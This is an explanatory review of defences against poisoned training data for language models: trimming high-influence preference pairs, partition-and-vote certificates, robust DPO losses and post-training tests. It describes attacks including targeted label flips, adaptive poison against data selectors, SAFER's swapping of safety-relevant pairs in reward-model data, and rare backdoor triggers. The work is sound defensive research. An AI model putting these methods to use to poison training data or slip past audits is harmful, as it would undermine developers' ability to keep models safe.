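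Insecure code might be easier to catch by its gradient, but the evidence is mixed. *Follow the Gradient* compared insecure programs with matching secure ones to test whether the insecure program's gradient was more like those of harmful answers. It was in 86.5% of pairs with a Mistral model but only 60.4% with a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models had already been trained on the insecure code, which a developer filtering new data would want to avoid.

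Neither the SEAL nor the LARF experiments included an attacker who adapted the poison to the filter. SEAL's unsafe examples came from an existing dataset, and LARF's were ordinary instruction data that happened to weaken safety. Both sets of results are therefore better evidence about accidental harm than about a supplier who knows how the developer filters data. Ren and colleagues left SEAL and LARF out of their attack experiments.

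### Random selection and limits on suppliers

Random selection doesn't depend on assumptions about the poison, and it worked well against the refusals that Ren and colleagues had adapted to LESS. But the attacker can still submit more examples, and if the selector randomly picks 15% of the data, about 15% of the attacker's examples will reach training.

A developer who wants some of the benefits of scoring can combine it with random selection. For example, they could keep the highest-scoring half of the pool and then choose 30% of that half at random, which leaves 15% of the pool. Even a perfectly adapted poisoned example would have only a 30% chance of being selected, so the expected enrichment of poison would be at most 0.30 / 0.15, or 2. Selecting the top 15% by score alone allows a maximum of 6.67. The random step would also discard many of the best clean examples.

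Choosing one selector at random for the whole pool would protect the developer less. If the choice were between DEITA and IFD, the insecure code would have an enrichment of 6.67 half the time and 0 the other half. The average would be 3.3, but the developer trains on only one selection.

The developer could also apply the budget separately to each supplier. If the developer keeps 15% of every supplier's examples, someone who provides 1% of the pool provides 1% of the training data, however high their examples score. Splitting the poison among several accounts doesn't raise this limit, though it does help an attacker avoid CONCERT's audit. All of a dishonest supplier's selected examples could still be poisoned, and 1% may be plenty for a backdoor. The rule would also keep the same percentage of an honest supplier's examples whether their data was excellent or poor. There seems to be no published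 test of either the two-stage random rule or the supplier limit against adaptive poison.

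## Can training limit the harm of poison that gets through?

Some poison will probably get past any selector, but a developer can still train in a way that limits its effect. If the poison consists of swapped preference labels, the developer can estimate the largest possible effect of each pair in advance, because in Yang and colleagues' simplified model of DPO, swapping a pair's labels always changes the training gradient by the same amount.

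### Dropping the pairs that could do the most damage

In this log-linear model, the size of that change is β‖v‖, where v is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The size therefore depends only on how much the two answers' features differ.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) turns this into a defence called Trim-K Robust-DPO. The developer ranks the pairs by β‖v‖, drops the K pairs with the highest scores, and trains on the rest. K is the largest number of labels the developer assumes an attacker might have swapped. The method doesn't identify which pairs are poisoned, and an attacker can't change a pair's score by swapping its labels, because that only turns v into −v.

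Suppose there are N pairs, and let δ be the highest score among those that remain. Yang and colleagues compare the gradient the developer trains on with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full, clean dataset. For any attack with at most K swaps, the two differ by at most:

bias from dropping data + surviving attack effect

where bias ≤ (Kδ + sum of the K dropped scores) / N

and surviving attack effect ≤ Kδ / (N − K)

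For example, suppose there are 10,000 pairs, with K = 500 and β = 0.1, and v has an average length of 1.6 in the dropped pairs and at most 1.2 in the others. The dropped scores add up to 500 × 0.16 = 80, and Kδ is 500 × 0.12 = 60. The bias is then at most 140 / 10,000 = 0.014, and the surviving attack effect is at most 60 / 9,500 = 0.0063, for a total of at most about 0.020.

Without trimming, the worst attack would swap the 500 highest-scoring pairs and change the gradient by at most 80 / 10,000 = 0.008. Trimming reduces that effect by about a fifth, but may add a bias larger than the reduction. The formula's limit on the bias is never smaller than the worst attack's effect on ordinary DPO, so the bound can't show that trimming helps. The actual bias can be much smaller than the limit, and is zero if the remaining pairs have the same average gradient as the full dataset.

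The effect on the trained parameters is at most this total divided by μ, a measure of how sharply the loss curves. If the loss is nearly flat, a small error in the gradient can move the parameters a long way. Yang and colleagues therefore also test a version with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty adds a constant λ to μ, but it adds as much as λR to the bias, where R is the furthest that training moves the parameters.

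Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the K highest-scoring ones less weight:

weight = e^(−(K + 1 − rank) / τ)

The main experiment uses K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, which gives the highest-scoring pair a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway down the top K a weight of 0.30, and the last pair a weight of almost 1.

### How well trimming works

In the main experiment, each attack swapped 30% of the labels in 160,000 training pairs from SHP, the dataset of Reddit answers. The researchers trained a log-linear model on text features from a small, frozen language model. They then compared its probabilities for 100 candidate answers with those of a model trained on clean data, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

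One attack swapped the pairs with the largest β‖v‖. A targeted attack chose swaps that would push the model in the opposite direction from clean training.

| Method | No attack | Random swaps | Highest-scoring pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Penalty alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
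| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The zeros for trimming in the first column apply when the developer knows there is no attack and sets K to 0. With K = 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K scores 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K scores 0.007. Trim-K also scores 0.018 when the attacker swaps the highest-scoring pairs, because it drops every swapped pair and the only remaining harm comes from losing data.

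Trimming alone made the targeted attack worse. The 48,000 pairs that Trim-K dropped included only 42% of the swapped pairs, along with many clean pairs that would have counteracted the remaining swapped pairs. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, and trimming reduced the distance by a further 9%. WDPO, an existing method designed for changes in the type of data, did slightly better at 0.103. It also penalises movement away from the starting model, and it scored 0.096 even without an attack.

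Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. These scores compare only two answers per prompt, so they are on a different scale from those above:

| Dataset | DPO, 5% swapped | Trim-K with penalty, 5% | DPO, 30% swapped | Penalty alone, 30% | Trim-K with penalty, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
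| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 5% of the labels swapped, the defence left the model at least twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. An outside supplier is more likely to control 5% of the data than 30%, so this defence could easily do a developer more harm than the attack.

Choosing K is also hard. When 20% of the labels were swapped, the researchers picked the K that brought the model closest to one trained on clean data, a comparison a real developer couldn't make. Even so, only 15 of the 36 values they chose were large enough for the guarantee to apply.

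The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary language models. In a neural network, the effect of swapping a label changes as the parameters change, so a pair that looks harmless at the start may matter more later. The loss also lacks the bowl shape that the proof relies on. Yang and colleagues tried the method on a tiny network with eight hidden units, again with 30% of labels swapped. The distance was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with both the penalty and trimming. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered it further to 0.106. They haven't tested the method on a full language model.

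### How trimming differs from choosing small reward gaps

Reward-gap selection seems to do the opposite of Trim-K, since it looks for pairs with large gradients and Trim-K drops pairs that could have them. But they measure different parts of the gradient:

length of a pair's gradient = σ(−gap) × β‖v‖

A small-gap selector favours a large first factor, while Trim-K removes pairs with a large second factor. In the log-linear model, the gap is β times the dot product of v with the direction and distance that training has moved the parameters. Suppose β is 1 and the scoring model has moved by (3, 0):

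| Pair | v | Trim-K score | Gap | Weight σ(−gap) | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar answers | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Easy pair | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The same pair, swapped | (−1.5, 0) | 1.5 | −4.5 | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| Answers that differ in a new way | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A selector that keeps the lowest gaps would rank the swapped pair highest and the honest easy pair lowest. Trim-K gives these two pairs the same score and would drop both, so it agrees with the selector about the honest easy pair but not the swapped one. The methods also disagree about the last pair, which may be useful because it teaches the model something new.

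The size of a pair's gap can't exceed its Trim-K score times the distance the parameters have moved (3 here). Very negative gaps therefore occur only in pairs with fairly high Trim-K scores. Trimming before selection would remove the most extreme swapped pairs, though swapped pairs with moderate scores might still have the lowest gaps among the remaining pairs.

Trimming after selection is riskier. If 100 of 10,000 pairs are swapped and all 100 survive a selector that keeps 10% of the pairs, the swapped share K/N rises from 1% to 10%, and the limits on the bias and on the surviving attack both rise roughly tenfold. There seems to be no published test of selection and trimming together.

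### Training separate models and letting them vote

Another approach gives a guarantee without measuring the examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one of several groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example's content. A separate model is trained on each group, and the models vote on every prediction. A new poisoned example ends up in only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

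Suppose 11 models, each trained on a separate group of examples, vote 8–3 that an email is spam. Two poisoned examples could at worst make the vote 6–5, which leaves the answer unchanged, but a third could reverse it. An attacker must change more votes than half the winning margin, though exactly half can be enough depending on how the developer breaks ties. Editing an existing example counts as two changes because the original and edited versions may belong to different groups.

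The guarantee holds for any payload, however well the attacker knows the method. It is also very conservative, because it assumes that one poisoned example completely controls a model. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images on handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that the protection also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

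A selector can weaken the guarantee. If each example's score is independent of the rest of the pool, 100 poisoned examples that enter the top 15% push out 100 clean ones, so up to 200 groups could change instead of 100. If the developer computes the scores with a model trained on the pool, a single poisoned example could change every score and affect every group.

The counting argument suggests dividing the pool first and then running the selector separately within each group. A poisoned example could then affect only its own group, even if the selector trained its scoring model on that group. The selector could still concentrate poison in that group, but the guarantee already assumes that the attacker controls any group with poison in it. The main disadvantage is that each selector would have less data.

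*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models, which vote on each word-piece. It distinguishes between an attacker changing the answer at all and forcing a particular harmful answer, which is often harder. If 20 models split 9, 8 and 3 between three words, moving one vote from the first word to the second changes the winner. Making the third word win outright takes five changed votes, for example leaving a split of 6, 6 and 8.

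The largest experiment divided 50,000 examples of AI agents using software tools into 500 groups of 100 and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each group. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples (0.5% of the data) to make the models choose a different valid tool call. Together, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model before this training.

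Answering a request took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

Using more groups raises the number of poisoned examples the vote can withstand, but leaves each model with less data. A harder task that needs thousands of examples per model would therefore get a much weaker guarantee from the same dataset. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that, with the most data-efficient learning method, voting is within a constant factor of the best achievable robustness.

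The guarantees for preference training were smaller because Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 groups, so they tested at most nine poisoned pairs. With nine, they could guarantee for 26 to 55% of prompts that an attacker couldn't force the first word-piece of a chosen unsafe answer. The figure rose to 93 to 99% when the attacker had to affect many prompts at once with the same nine pairs.

Voting also worked against attacks far too large for the guarantee to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention particular companies, people or topics. The highest attack success rate fell from 49% with one model to 6% with the vote. Every group contained poison, so the counting argument doesn't explain this. Perhaps the models mentioned the target at different points in their answers and outvoted one another.

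### Why losses for random mistakes fail against chosen ones

People often make mistakes when comparing answers, so researchers have developed versions of DPO for data with wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability ε of being wrong, independently of the others. Their robust loss, rDPO, subtracts some of the loss that the pair would have with its labels swapped:

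rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × loss − ε × loss with labels swapped] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the correct label has a gap of 2, so the loss is 0.13 for the correct label and 2.13 for the swapped one. The formula gives −0.12 when the recorded label is right and 2.38 when it is wrong. Over many pairs, these errors cancel out, because the average is 0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 2.38, or about 0.13, which is the loss on the correct label.

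They don't cancel if an attacker chooses which labels to swap. Suppose 10% of the pairs are about medicine, and the attacker swaps the labels on all of those and no others. The error rate is 10% overall but 100% for medicine and 0% for everything else, so rDPO treats the wrong medical labels as mostly right.

The rDPO gradient shows why this can be worse than doing nothing. Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for the weight on each pair simplifies to:

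rDPO weight = σ(−gap) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

The first term is the ordinary DPO weight, which shrinks towards zero once the model has learned a label. The second term never shrinks and is 0.75 at ε = 0.3, so every pair keeps pushing the model strongly towards its recorded label. When labels are wrong at random, the extra pushes from wrong labels cancel those from an equal share of right ones, but when an attacker chooses which labels to swap, the extra pushes can add up in the attacker's direction.

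Yang and colleagues tested rDPO with the correct overall error rate of 30%. Under random swaps it performed best, ending up 0.010 from the clean model, compared with 0.041 for ordinary DPO. But under the targeted attack its distance was 1.079, almost four times that of ordinary DPO.

An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it. Its weight is σ(−gap) − ε, which is zero at a gap of 2.2 when ε is 0.1 and negative beyond that. This limits how strongly the model learns incorrect labels, but also how strongly it learns correct ones.

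Newer losses let the error rate vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), for example, models the probability of a wrong label separately for each pair. An attacker can still choose swaps that don't fit this model.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each preference pair a weight, where 1 means trust the label, 0.5 means ignore it and 0 means reverse it. Training alternates between updating the language model and lowering the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the model's preferences. With 10 to 30% of labels flipped, the resulting model won more comparisons than a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.

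This method is more promising against an attacker because its theory allows the wrong labels to follow any pattern related to the answers' features. But it requires the first round of ordinary DPO to point the model in roughly the right direction. If an attacker has reversed that direction, the method could start treating honest labels as errors.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a single label. Even with the true preference model, and with swapped and honest labels equally likely, the chance of wrongly deciding whether a label is swapped is at least:

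error = 1 / (1 + e^|gap|)

This is 50% at a gap of 0, 12% at a gap of 2 and 0.2% at a gap of 6. A developer with a trustworthy model can therefore detect swapped easy pairs most easily, although a small-gap selector puts them first. Swapped close calls are nearly impossible to identify without asking another person.

### Testing the finished model

A developer can also test the model after training, but general ability tests may miss the harm, as MMLU and HumanEval did in Ren and colleagues' experiments. HumanEval checks whether programs work, not whether they are secure.

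Reward models can have the same problem. *SAFER* describes an attack that splits a reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features and finds 32 related to safety. The researchers used these features to find the preference pairs that most strongly taught safe behaviour, then swapped the labels on those pairs. Swapping a small share substantially lowered the retrained reward model's safety score but hardly affected its score for ordinary chat. The researchers also used the features to remove the pairs that contributed least to safety, which improved the safety score.

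Tests for particular payloads work much better when the behaviour is common. If a model refuses 19% of harmless requests, as it did after Ren and colleagues' attack on LESS, 20 varied requests have a 98.5% chance of revealing at least one refusal. Subtler changes need larger tests. On 100 true-or-false questions, chance alone can easily move a score by five percentage points, which would hide most of the damage from the false facts.

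Broader audits don't require the developer to guess the payload, but their findings can be vague, as they were for the models poisoned with Phantom Transfer.

Developers could also check whether the selector caused a problem by training a second model on a random sample of the same pool and giving both models the same tests. This comparison would have exposed the refusals in Ren and colleagues' experiment with LESS. The main drawback is that it requires another training run.

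Backdoors are much harder to find by testing ordinary prompts. If a trigger appears in one of every million such prompts, a test with 10,000 of them has a 99% chance of missing it. A developer who suspects a backdoor would have to search for the trigger or retrain without the suspicious data.
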